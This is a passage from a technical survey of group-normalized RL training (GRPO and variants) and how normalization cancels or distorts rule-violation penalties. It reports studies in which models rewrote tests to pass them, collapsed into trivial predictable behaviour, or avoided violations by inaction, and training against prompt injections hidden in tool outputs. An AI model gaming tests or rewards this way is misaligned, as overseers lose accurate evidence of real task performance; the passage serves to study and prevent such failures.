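$$\sigma_r^2=\sigma_s^2+\lambda^2\sigma_v^2-2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,v)$$

In the running example, the variance of success is 0.25 and the variance of violation is (3/8)(5/8) = 0.234. The covariance is the share of rollouts that both succeed and violate, minus $pq$, or 0.25 − 0.1875 = 0.0625. With λ = 0.5, the total variance is 0.25 + 0.0586 − 0.0625 = 0.246, and its square root is the 0.496 found earlier. The covariance is positive because violating rollouts succeed more often than clean ones, and here the covariance term subtracts slightly more than the violation term adds.

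| λ | Standard deviation | Weight of the penalty | Weight of the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.499 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.496 | 1.01 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 0.599 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.968 | 2.07 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 4.737 | 2.11 | 0.21 |

The penalty's weight levels off at about 2.1 as λ grows, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. Raising λ from 2 to 10 adds almost nothing to the penalty's weight but reduces the task reward's weight by four-fifths. A penalty of 0.01 has a weight of 0.02 in this group, but a weight of 3.0, about 150 times as much, in a group with equal outcomes and one violation.

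With several rules, the penalties share a denominator, and Girgis and colleagues show that changing one penalty therefore changes the weight of the task reward and of every other penalty. In the running example, raising λ for forbidden edits from 0.5 to 2 roughly doubles the standard deviation, so a small separate penalty for submitting untested code would lose about half its weight. This causes problems when a multiplier adjusts automatically to the violation rate, so Girgis and colleagues normalize each component separately. The next section examines that method.

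### When every rollout breaks the rule

A penalty doesn't change the advantages if all eight rollouts in a group break the rule equally, so a nearly universal violation is hard to train away. If an agent breaks the rule 99 percent of the time, only 8 percent of groups of eight contain a clean rollout. A single clean rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 when the outcomes are equal, but most groups provide no training signal about the rule.

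With 64 rollouts per group, the share of groups that contain at least one clean rollout rises to 47 percent. Deducting λ for each violation can also restore a signal if some rollouts commit more violations than others. Another option is to subtract a fixed amount from the advantage of each forbidden edit after normalization, as in the previous section's example. The group mean doesn't cancel this deduction, so it discourages the edit even when every rollout contains it. But it doesn't show the agent what to do instead, so Li and Shi added demonstrations.

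### When a group has only two rollouts

In a group of two rollouts, the one with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however small the difference in reward. Vojnovic and Yun point out that GRPO then learns only from which output is better, much like methods that train on pairwise preferences.

This leaves very few distinct settings for a violation penalty. With any λ between 0 and 1, a violating success still ranks above a clean failure, as it does under the task reward alone, so the penalty changes the result only when both rollouts succeed or both fail. A penalty of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as one of 0.99. At λ = 1, a violating success and a clean failure tie, and above 1 the clean failure ranks higher.

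Suppose the trainer draws random pairs of rollouts from an agent with the same mix of rollouts as the running example. Without a penalty, a violating success has an average advantage of +0.5. This falls to +0.25 for any λ between 0 and 1, and to −0.5 for any λ above 1. Averaged over all violating rollouts, including failures, the advantage falls from +0.17 without a penalty to −0.13 with even the smallest one. Whether a tiny penalty is enough again depends on whether the successful and failed violations share a command.

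### Normalizing over steps instead of rollouts

So far, the group has consisted of eight total scores. If the trainer scores each step instead, the software may normalize over all the steps in the group, and the advantages can be much larger. Suppose one of the group's 40 steps breaks a rule, so the step rewards are 39 zeros and one −λ. Each clean step then gets an advantage of +0.16, and the violating step gets −6.2. λ cancels again. In a pool of $n$ rewards, the largest possible advantage is $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 2.65 for eight rollouts but 14 for 200 steps.

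If the trainer then adds up the normalized rewards from each step onward, the +0.16 becomes a bonus for length. Suppose the 40 steps come from two clean rollouts of 8 and 20 steps and a violating one of 12. The first step of the short clean rollout gets 8 × 0.16 = +1.3, and the first step of the long one gets 20 × 0.16 = +3.2, so the update favors the longer one even though neither broke a rule. In the violating rollout, the steps after the violation also get a positive advantage, which is larger when more steps follow the violation.

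The paper that introduced GRPO includes a version that normalizes step rewards across the whole group, then gives each token the sum of the normalized rewards from the current step onward. Its rewards came from a model that scored every step of a mathematical solution. The length bonus is easier to see with a violation penalty. Nearly all steps have a reward of zero, so subtracting the negative mean turns each of them into a small gain, and longer attempts accumulate more of these gains. A trainer can avoid this by adding up the raw penalties for each attempt before comparing the totals, or by not subtracting the mean.

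### The Dark Room experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows what can happen when a small reward dominates uniform groups. Wang trained Qwen3 models on the household tasks of ALFWorld, where success earned 10 and failure 0. At each step, the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location. A program scored the prediction, and the agent received the change in this score since the previous step, multiplied by 0.1. These rewards could add up to at most 0.1 over an episode, or 1 percent of the reward for success. Each invalid action subtracted 0.1 from the reward. The software normalized over all the steps in a group, up to 200.

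The 4-billion-parameter model trained with the prediction reward solved 0.7 percent of 140 evaluation games, compared with 42.9 percent for the same model trained without it. It had learned to make its surroundings predictable instead of doing the task. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that minimizes surprise doesn't simply stay in a dark room. In a replay, a smaller collapsed model visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and mostly repeated its previous action. Only 0.5 percent of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3 percent for the healthy model, so a trainer who looked only at rule violations would have chosen the collapsed model.

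The cause was the cancellation described above. When all four rollouts in a group failed, the only remaining reward differences came from the prediction reward and the invalid-action penalty, and normalization scaled them up to full-sized advantages. Wang tried prediction coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages in all-fail groups reached about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2, respectively, with no clear trend, and the success rate fell to 1 percent or less each time. Gradually reducing the coefficient to zero also failed unless it reached zero before performance began to decline.

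Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. The model then solved 52.9 percent of the games with the prediction reward and 57.9 percent without it, so the reward brought no measurable benefit. Removing the division after a collapse did not restore the model within 50 training steps. On WebShop, the simulated shop, the success rate was 0.5 percent with the division and 57.5 percent without it, close to the baseline's 60 percent. PPO, which uses no group statistics, also avoided the collapse.

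A small violation penalty doesn't necessarily make an agent collapse. None of the baselines collapsed, although they all included the invalid-action penalty, used the same normalization and started with many failed groups. One likely reason is that a penalty stops varying once the agent learns to avoid the violation, whereas the prediction reward kept fluctuating.

In a control experiment, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random rewards of the same variance. Success during training fell to 23.4 percent from a baseline of 49.5 percent, but the model did not collapse completely. Complete collapse therefore also seems to require a reward that the agent can increase through its own behavior. A violation penalty that the agent can avoid by doing nothing would meet that condition, though Wang did not test one. Most of the experiments used a single seed, and all the main comparisons used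 one model family.

### Why rare, serious violations can lose weight

Normalization can also weaken a large penalty. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a driving planner trained with GRPO. The planner's reward combined comfort, speed and progress, and fell to zero if the car collided or left the drivable area. Before GRPO training, nearly 80 percent of the groups contained no safety violation, and the rewards within each of these groups differed mainly because of minor factors such as comfort.

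The same thing could happen to the coding agent. Suppose the trainer adds a bonus of 0.02 for concise code. In one group, all eight rollouts succeed within the rules and half earn the bonus, so the advantages are +1 and −1. In another, all eight succeed, none earns the bonus and half make a forbidden edit, penalized by λ = 1, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. The update gives the bonus as much weight as a penalty 50 times as large. If groups without violations are much more common, style will affect training far more than violations do.

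In Tang and colleagues' simulations, ordinary GRPO raised the planner's progress score from 91.6 to 94.1 but lowered its collision-avoidance score from 94.8 to 93.9. Replacing each group's standard deviation with one fixed constant let groups with large differences in reward keep their larger gradients. This raised the collision-avoidance score to 97.3 but erased most of the gain in progress, leaving that score at 91.9. The experiment used a driving planner with its own reward formula, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to language-model agents, but the arithmetic of normalization is the same.

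Besides cancelling a penalty in uniform groups, group normalization changes its weight in other groups. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages in all groups similar in size, so a penalty gains weight when other reward differences in the group are small and loses weight when the penalty itself creates a large spread.

### Removing the standard deviation

The best-known alternative is Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). The first of its two changes is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, which leaves $A_i=r_i-\bar r$, so the advantage again depends on the size of the penalty λ. If all eight rollouts in a group fail and one also breaks the rule, that rollout's advantage is −0.875λ, or about −0.009 for a penalty of 0.01 and −0.875 for a penalty of 1.

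The signs of the advantages stay the same, however, so in the running example a violating success still has a positive advantage until λ exceeds 0.8. Clean failures in an all-fail group still receive a positive advantage, but only λ/8 each, which the trainer can make as small as necessary by lowering λ. A group in which every rollout violates equally still gives no signal about the rule.

Ordinary GRPO averages over each trajectory's tokens, so the penalty on a forbidden edit counts for less in a long trajectory than in a short one. Dr. GRPO's second change is to divide by a constant instead, so the penalty's weight doesn't depend on the trajectory's length.

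Removing the length division, like using the token mean discussed earlier, gives long trajectories more influence overall. With an end-of-episode penalty, that extra influence also applies to all the compliant calls around the violation. Removing the division therefore works better when the penalty is on the offending action than when it is on the whole trajectory.

Dropping the standard deviation also shrinks the update. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the advantages become nearly three times smaller with one success in a group of eight, and up to ten times smaller in groups of 64 to 128. The trainer may need to raise the learning rate. The balance with the KL penalty also shifts, as discussed in a later section.

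Evidence on task performance is mixed. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the two versions on grade-school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO scored 52.9 and 54.4 percent on two seeds, and a run with ordinary GRPO scored 52.6 percent. The difference is no larger than the spread between seeds. Wang's agents without the prediction reward scored 57.9 percent without the standard deviation and 42.9 percent with it, but each figure comes from a single run.

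### The standard deviation as an adaptive step size

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) make a serious case for keeping the division, which they explain as a way of choosing a suitable step size for each task. Large steps can overshoot where a function curves sharply, so optimization methods take smaller steps there. For a simplified model with rewards of 0 and 1, they proved that low reward variance guarantees low curvature. Tasks that the model almost always solves or almost always fails have low variance, so they can tolerate larger steps, and dividing by their small standard deviation provides them.

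In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, standard GRPO scored higher than the version without division after 300 iterations, by about 3 percentage points on the easier problems and 7 on the harder ones. The advantage appeared once success rates varied more from problem to problem. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training set, the two versions performed about equally.

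Bay and Yearick describe the same effect in terms of update size. For rewards of 0 and 1, the GRPO update equals the standard deviation times the difference between the average gradient directions of correct and incorrect outputs. Without division by the standard deviation, the update equals the variance times that difference. Rare successes therefore count for more under GRPO, and in a simulated training run, GRPO improved on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled.

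The same formula gives a reason to normalize when violations are rare. When all task outcomes in a group are equal, the update against a violation has size $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ with division by the standard deviation and $\lambda q(1-q)$ without it. For one violation in eight rollouts, these sizes are 0.33 and 0.11λ, so with λ = 1 the division makes GRPO's update against the violation three times as large.

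But an adaptive step size helps the model make progress on each task at a reasonable speed, whereas λ sets how much a violation matters relative to completing the task. Ge and colleagues analyze a single reward of 0 or 1 for answer correctness, not a mixture of task rewards and penalties. Wang argues that their defense fails when a tiny additional reward supplies most of the variation in a group, as the prediction reward did. A fixed constant like Tang and colleagues' gives up the adaptation but preserves the relative importance of large and small differences.

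### Filtering out groups with equal outcomes

Trainers often discard uniform groups to save computation. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, samples additional tasks and keeps only those with both correct and incorrect answers. This loses nothing when the task reward is the only reward, because the discarded groups would have had advantages of zero, but it can remove useful groups when there is also a violation penalty. If all eight rollouts repair the test and three of them make a forbidden edit, filtering by correctness discards the group even though its total rewards differ.

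The filter removes more all-success groups as the agent improves, just when violations are the main thing left to correct. At a success rate of 95 percent, two-thirds of the groups of eight contain only successes, and at 99 percent the figure is 92 percent. If the forbidden edit guarantees that the test passes and every other approach succeeds too, no group for that task ever reaches the update, so the penalty never applies to the edit.

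The simplest correction is to filter on the total reward after subtracting penalties, which keeps the group with three forbidden edits in the batch. But if the software still divides by the standard deviation, λ cancels, and the group affects the update at full strength whatever λ the trainer chose. When all rollouts fail, this includes reinforcing the clean failures. Filtering on the total reward therefore works best with a fixed scale, which lets λ determine how much these groups count.

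In Wang's experiments, discarding all-fail groups prevented the collapse while keeping the division by the standard deviation. The model solved 40.7 percent of the games, about as many as the baseline but fewer than the 52.9 percent it solved without the division. The filter removed between 23 and 77 percent of the samples at each step.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes this kind of filtering for concentrating training on tasks of medium difficulty. It instead samples more rollouts for harder tasks, so that fewer groups have uniform outcomes. If an agent succeeds 5 percent of the time, 66 percent of groups of eight contain only failures, compared with 19 percent of groups of 32. The larger groups require four times as many rollouts on those tasks.

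## Normalizing the penalty separately from the task reward

When all the rollouts in a group have the same outcome, GRPO divides the penalty by a standard deviation that the penalty alone produced, so λ cancels. A trainer can avoid this by giving successes and violations a standard deviation each. The trainer normalizes both within the group, multiplies the violation score by a weight $w$, and subtracts it from the success score:

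$$A_i=\frac{s_i-p}{\sigma_s}-w\,\frac{v_i-q}{\sigma_v},\qquad \sigma_s=\sqrt{p(1-p)},\quad \sigma_v=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

The success term is zero if all rollouts succeed or all fail, and the violation term is zero if all or none violate the rule. Li and Shi's RLVP separates its task reward from its penalties and credits in the same way.

### The running example with two standard deviations

Half of the eight rollouts succeed, so the normalized success score is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Three of the eight violate the rule, so the standard deviation of the violation indicator is 0.484, and the normalized violation score is 0.625/0.484 = 1.29 for a violation and −0.77 for a clean rollout. With a penalty weight of w, a rollout that succeeds but violates the rule has an advantage of 1 − 1.29w, which is negative when w exceeds 0.77.

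| w | Violating success (1, 2) | Clean success (3, 4) | Clean failure (6, 7, 8) | Violating failure (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.35 | +1.39 | −0.61 | −1.65 |
| 0.77 | 0.00 | +1.60 | −0.40 | −2.00 |
| 1 | −0.29 | +1.77 | −0.23 | −2.29 |
| 2 | −1.58 | +2.55 | +0.55 | −3.58 |

For weights up to 1, these numbers are close to those for a summed penalty, because successes and violations happen to have similar standard deviations here. Within a single group, a weight of w strikes the same balance as a summed penalty of

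$$\lambda=w\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_v}$$

With w = 0.77, this gives the break-even penalty of 0.8 found earlier. So separate normalization changes how the balance shifts from one group to the next, but it doesn't make any new balance possible within a group.

The difference is clearest when every rollout in a group gets the same task reward. If all eight rollouts fail and one breaks the rule, the violating rollout gets an advantage of −2.65w and each clean one gets +0.38w. With a weight of 0.01, the violating rollout's advantage is −0.026 instead of −2.65. The weight also sets the size of the advantages in groups of two. If both rollouts succeed and one breaks the rule, the clean rollout gets +w and the violating one gets −w, whereas GRPO would give +1 and −1 for any λ.

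The trainer has to apply the penalty's weight after normalizing. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of this method and proves that its ranking of outputs stays the same if the trainer multiplies any of the rewards by a positive number. The paper presents this as a convenience, since nobody has to match the scales of different reward models. But it also means that multiplying the raw violations by 0.01 before normalizing them has no effect.

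### Rare violations and false alarms

The general condition for a violating success to get a negative advantage is

$$w>\sqrt{\frac{(1-p)\,q}{p\,(1-q)}}$$

| Successes | Violations | Break-even λ (summed) | Break-even w (separate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 32 of 64 | 1 of 64 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1.40 | 2.05 |

As violations become rarer, the break-even λ levels off near 0.5, while the break-even w keeps falling. A single violator among 64 rollouts has a normalized violation score of 7.9. With w = 0.5, its advantage drops by about 4, and the balance between penalty and task reward in that group is the same as with a summed penalty of 2.

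The effective penalty for a violation depends on the violation rate q as well as on w. With very large groups, the update penalizes a small increase in q at a rate of $w/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ per unit, which is 2w when half the rollouts break the rule and about 10w when one in a hundred does. It therefore rewards a drop from 2 percent to 1 percent much more than a drop from 51 to 50. A trainer may want this for a rule that the agent must never break. *Beyond Variance* (2026) deliberately uses the same amplification in mathematics training. It pairs a hard problem that the model rarely solves with an easy one that it rarely fails, so that the rare successes and rare failures both get large advantages.

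The amplification applies equally to false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one clean success in a group of 64, half of which succeed. With w = 0.5, that rollout's advantage falls from +1 to −2.97, whereas a summed penalty of 0.5 would lower it to about +0.02. Random false alarms average out over many groups, but detectors tend to repeat the same mistakes. If the detector mistakes a particular legitimate command for a violation, training will strongly discourage that command, and the effect per alarm will grow as real violations disappear.

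Small variances also make the update noisier. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise in the reward, the minimum error of GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward's variance. By this result, the minimum error for the violation score is about 16 times higher when one rollout in 64 breaks the rule than when half do, at equal group size.

The amplification is smaller when measured over a whole batch. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) adds up the squared advantages that each reward contributes. With separate normalization, every group in which a reward varies contributes the same amount, so the reward's total is proportional to the share of such groups. If an agent breaks a rule in 1 percent of rollouts and succeeds in half, violations vary in about 8 percent of groups of eight, and outcomes vary in 99 percent. With w = 1,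 the penalty's total is therefore about 8 percent of the task reward's. The penalty strongly discourages violations in the few groups that contain one, but most of the batch provides no information about the rule.

Zheng and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each rare reward by the square root of the ratio of the shares, up to a cap. In the example, the violation score would count 3.6 times as much. They tested the method on output format and length, where a program checks compliance exactly. If a violation detector makes mistakes, the factor would also apply to its false alarms. Their main version strengthens only positive advantages, which for a violation score belong to the clean rollouts. It would give clean failures more credit without penalizing the violation more heavily.

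A simpler safeguard is a floor under $\sigma_v$. With a floor of 0.3, no violation can score above 3.3, however large the group. *TRiMS* (2026) takes the standard deviation of the total reward over the whole batch, which keeps groups with a single success from dominating the update. But applying this method to the violation score alone would give rare violations higher scores. At a violation rate of 1 percent, the batch standard deviation is about 0.1, so one violator in a group of eight would score 8.8 instead of 2.65.

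### GDPO and the combinations that summing merges

Separate normalization became widely known through NVIDIA's Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a group of two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. In a group of two, GRPO's advantages depend only on which rollout has the higher total, so they are −0.71 and +0.71 (dividing by $G-1$ in the standard deviation) whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. When one rollout meets neither goal, the other therefore gets the same credit for meeting both goals as for meeting one. With separate normalization, the advantages for totals of 0 and 2 are −1.41 and +1.41.

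In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the point to continuous rewards for image captions. They prove that, with the other rollouts held fixed, a rollout's GRPO advantage depends only on its total reward, so an accurate but clumsy caption gets the same advantage as a fluent but inaccurate one with the same total.

This loss of information matters less when there is only one violation penalty. With λ = 0.5, the four kinds of rollout in the running example score 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so summing keeps them distinct. At λ = 1, a violating success ties with a clean failure, but separate normalization also produces a tie, at w = 0.97. The argument for separate normalization is stronger when a trainer sums equal penalties for many rules, because many different combinations then have the same total.

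After combining the normalized rewards, GDPO subtracts the mean over the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Each group already has a mean of zero, so this step only rescales the advantages by the same factor in every group, and the relative weight of the penalty stays as the trainer set it. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge.

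Liu and colleagues tested the method on tool calling with two small Qwen2.5 models. They gave one reward of 0 or 1 for output format and another from −3 to 3 for how well the tool calls matched a reference. Each number below is an average over five runs.

| Model and method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
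| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Dropping the standard deviation to preserve the meaning of λ, as Dr. GRPO does, could leave a small violation penalty too weak. In the experiment without it, the model learned the tool calls but never the format, possibly because the format reward was small next to the correctness reward. When the tool calls in a group were equally good, GRPO's division would have scaled the format differences up to full size, but without it they stayed small. Wang's household agents did much better without the division, but there the agent was better off ignoring the small reward.

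In a later comparison on a newer version of the same benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found a larger gain in format compliance. GDPO raised it from 81.0 to 97.1 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 88.8 to 96.6 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose by one to two points.

Even with separate normalization, the weights may not produce the priorities the trainer intends. Liu and colleagues also trained models on mathematics problems with rewards for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 made a clear difference. An agent can also easily avoid violations by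 doing nothing, so it might learn inaction before it learns the task even with a smaller w.

Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, though the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. The equivalent for violations would be a bonus for following the rules, given only if the agent also completes the task. Rollouts that fail without breaking a rule would then gain nothing, but rollout 5 would lose nothing for its forbidden edit.

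*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends the same kind of gating after four attempts to use GDPO with several reward channels. All four did worse than a single gated reward. These results are weak evidence against separate normalization itself, since one attempt was unstable and another ran out of memory.

### Letting the violation rate set the weight

Instead of choosing w, a trainer can choose how many violations to tolerate. In a constrained decision process, the agent maximizes its expected task reward $J_R$ while keeping its expected violation rate $J_C$ at or below a limit $d$. The standard way to solve such a problem is to give the constraint a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjust it during training:

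$$\mathcal L=J_R-\lambda\,(J_C-d),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

Here η is the step size. With a limit of 1 percent and the running example's violation rate of 37.5 percent, η = 0.1 would raise λ by 0.037 at each update until violations declined.

Constrained GRPO, the method of Girgis and colleagues, uses a variant in which the weights on the task reward and all the constraints add up to 1. If the single constraint in the running example has weight λ, the task reward has weight 1 − λ, and $w=\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. The break-even w of 0.77 corresponds to λ = 0.44. With this weighting, a constraint can take over the update almost completely if the agent keeps violating it.

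That feature needs an accurate detector. If the detector flags 2 percent of clean rollouts and the limit is 1 percent, the agent cannot satisfy the constraint by following the rule. The multiplier keeps rising, and the task reward loses weight, until the agent avoids whatever triggers the false alarms. The multiplier also cannot help when every rollout breaks the rule, because the normalized violation score it multiplies is then zero, however high the multiplier rises.

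The trainer must also decide whether to apply the multipliers to the raw rewards or to the normalized ones. Girgis and colleagues show that applying them before normalization replaces each multiplier with

$$\tilde\lambda_k=\lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_{C_k}}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_{C_k}$ is the standard deviation of violation $k$ within the group and $\sigma_S$ is that of the combined reward. The multiplier that takes effect therefore differs from the one that the update rule chose, and it varies from group to group. Normalizing first removes this distortion. It doesn't optimize the original constrained problem exactly, as the paper acknowledges, because the normalized scores have a different objective from the raw ones.

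The paper first compared the two orders in a small simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or draining its battery, with a limit of 1 percent for each violation. With separate normalization, the violation rates rose towards the limit and training varied less across five seeds. With summed rewards, both rates dropped almost to zero early and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. Girgis and colleagues count this against summing, because the agent left its allowance unused. A trainer with a strict rule might prefer this result, but it was an unintended effect of the normalization, and the same distortion can weaken a constraint.

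It did so in their driving experiments. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes, with limits on collisions, on leaving the drivable area and on driving in the wrong direction. The benchmark scores each scene from 0 to 1, and any scene with a serious violation scores 0. Stage one uses real scenes, and stage two uses synthetic scenes in which the planner has to correct its course.

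| Training | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, a violation zeroes the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, fixed weights, summed | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| GRPO, fixed weights, separate normalization | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO, summed | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, separate normalization | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with Lagrange multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 |

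(The fixed weights are those that Girgis and colleagues tuned to the starting model's weaknesses.)

Separate normalization helped with both fixed weights and adjustable multipliers. In stage one, the adjustable multipliers mattered more than separate normalization, since they brought even the version that summed the reward and penalty before normalizing well above the starting model. Zeroing the reward made the planner worse than before training, although the benchmark computes its score in much the same way. PPO with multipliers did best in stage two, so part of the case for Constrained GRPO is that it doesn't require training a critic.

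Under the summed version, the multiplier for leaving the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet the planner still missed the target and kept increasing its progress along the route. The same effect that lowered Plan-R1's collision-avoidance score probably explains this. In groups where no rollout left the drivable area, the division scaled up differences in the main reward, however small its weight had become. With separate normalization, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, but the planner made less progress along the route.

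On grade-school mathematics problems, the researchers made short answers the main reward and treated correctness, format and whole-number answers as constraints.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Constrained GRPO, summed | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, separate normalization | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |
| PPO with Lagrange multipliers | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |

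The table shows the share of correct answers. GDPO also normalizes separately, so its lower scores can't be due to the order of normalization. It had no target for correctness, and answers from its 7-billion-parameter model shrank to an average of 127 tokens, compared with 257 for Constrained GRPO. Separate normalization makes the weight predictable, but a person or an algorithm still has to choose it well.

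### Keeping the sum and changing only the denominator

Not everyone accepts that the penalty needs its own scale. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, leave the sum of the rewards as it is, minus the group mean, and change only what they divide it by. For a task reward and a penalty, the new denominator is

$$\sqrt{2-2\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between success and violation within the group. In the running example, ρ is 0.26 and the denominator is 1.22 for any positive λ. The break-even penalty remains 0.8. Each group's update points in the same direction as under GRPO, and only its size relative to other groups changes.

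The method drops any reward that doesn't vary within the group. When all rollouts have the same task outcome, only the penalty remains, and the denominator is 1. A violating rollout among seven clean ones then gets an advantage of −0.875λ, so λ doesn't cancel. This suits a trainer who wants λ to have the same effect in every group.

However, the formula can strongly reinforce violations when they coincide with success. Suppose four rollouts succeed by breaking the rule and four fail without breaking it. The correlation is then exactly 1, and the denominator is zero apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. With λ = 0.5, the successful rollouts score 0.25 above the mean, and dividing by that constant gives them an enormous positive advantage. GRPO would give them +1, and separate normalization with w = 0.5 would give them +0.5. An agent that can succeed only by breaking the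 rule would produce groups like this, so a trainer who uses this denominator for a violation penalty should set a minimum value for it.

Hu and colleagues' experiments would not have revealed the simplest form of the problem. In their security training, the agent earned 1 for completing a user's task and 1 for resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. Because these rewards are equal, the same pattern gives every rollout the same total, so the numerator is also zero.

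Those experiments are nevertheless among the closest to violation penalties for language-model agents. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of hidden malicious instructions that the models had not trained on, attacks succeeded less often with CorrGRPO than with GRPO for all three models, with rates falling from 8.8 to 5.5 percent, from 13.5 to 6.2 percent and from 13.9 to 8.0 percent. On AgentDojo, the training environment, the 3-billion-parameter model improved greatly, but the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, did slightly worse on the combined measure of usefulness and security.

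The paper compares CorrGRPO with GDPO only on code generation. CorrGRPO solved more problems on average at every model size. With the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, it solved 51.5 percent and GDPO solved 48.9 percent. GDPO performed about as well as GRPO with the three smaller models. None of the reward's seven parts was a violation penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which method handles such penalties better.

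### Must the penalty come before normalization?

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, call it essential to apply the penalty before group normalization, which seems to contradict Girgis and colleagues. They trained small models on programming problems in an environment where the model could rewrite the tests. Their method, Advantage Modification, works as follows:

1. From pairs of sentences that differ only in whether someone takes an illegitimate shortcut, they compute a direction in the model's internal activations.
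2. They score each rollout by how far its activations point in this direction, and normalize the scores within the group, with a floor of 0.1 under the standard deviation.
3. They reduce the reward of rollouts with above-average scores, either by subtracting an amount or by multiplying the reward by a factor.
4. GRPO normalizes the reduced rewards as usual.

A penalty subtracted from the finished advantage keeps its full size, whereas the group mean offsets part of a penalty subtracted from the reward. This contradicts Wu and Tang's argument that the group's statistics should reflect the penalty so that normalization doesn't undo it. Their experiments don't test a penalty applied after normalization, so they provide no evidence about which order works better. Their method also normalizes the violation score separately before adding it to the reward, so it combines the two approaches.

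The experiments do show that the size of the penalty matters greatly. Without intervention, Phi-4-mini, a 4-billion-parameter model, ended up hacking 99.9 percent of the time. With a coefficient of 2, subtraction reduced this to 64.8 percent and multiplication to 24.9 percent. Wu and Tang credit the multiplicative form with targeting high-reward hacks, but the two penalties also differ greatly in strength. A successful hack earns 3.5, and an honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5. For a hack one standard deviation above the group's average score, subtraction leaves a reward of 1.5, still more than the honest failure earns, while multiplication leaves −1.6. With a coefficient of 1, multiplication leaves 0.9, and the model hacked 84 percent of the time. The hacking rate falls sharply at about the point where a hack no longer earns more than an honest failure.

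### Separate policies instead of separate advantages

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reject both orders in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*. They argue that GDPO still combines the rewards into one number before each update, so conflicting goals still compete for the same change in the model's weights. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate policy for each reward and one negative policy that learns what counts as failure under any of the rewards. The policies share one language model and differ only in a learned prefix. To choose a token, PRISM multiplies each positive policy's score for it by a set amount, adds the results, and subtracts the negative policy's score. Users can change these multipliers without retraining the model.

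The results support PRISM more clearly than they support the criticism of GDPO. On tool calling, PRISM produced the correct format 95.2 percent of the time and GDPO 93.8 percent, and PRISM scored slightly higher on one measure of accuracy and slightly lower on another. On tests of helpfulness and safety, PRISM scored highest throughout, while GDPO did no better than summed rewards. This may be partly because Liang and colleagues' formula for GDPO normalizes the combined advantages within the group a second time, while the original GDPO normalizes them over the batch. In a group where all the rollouts fail, their version makes the weight on the penalty cancel again, which the original avoids. They also did not compare PRISM with adjustable multipliers.

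PRISM addresses a limit of the other methods, since no choice of normalization can remove a conflict between succeeding at the task and obeying a rule. But it has to run every policy at each token, so computation grows with the number of rewards. Anyone running the model can also change the weights, which adds flexibility but lets them weaken a safety rule.

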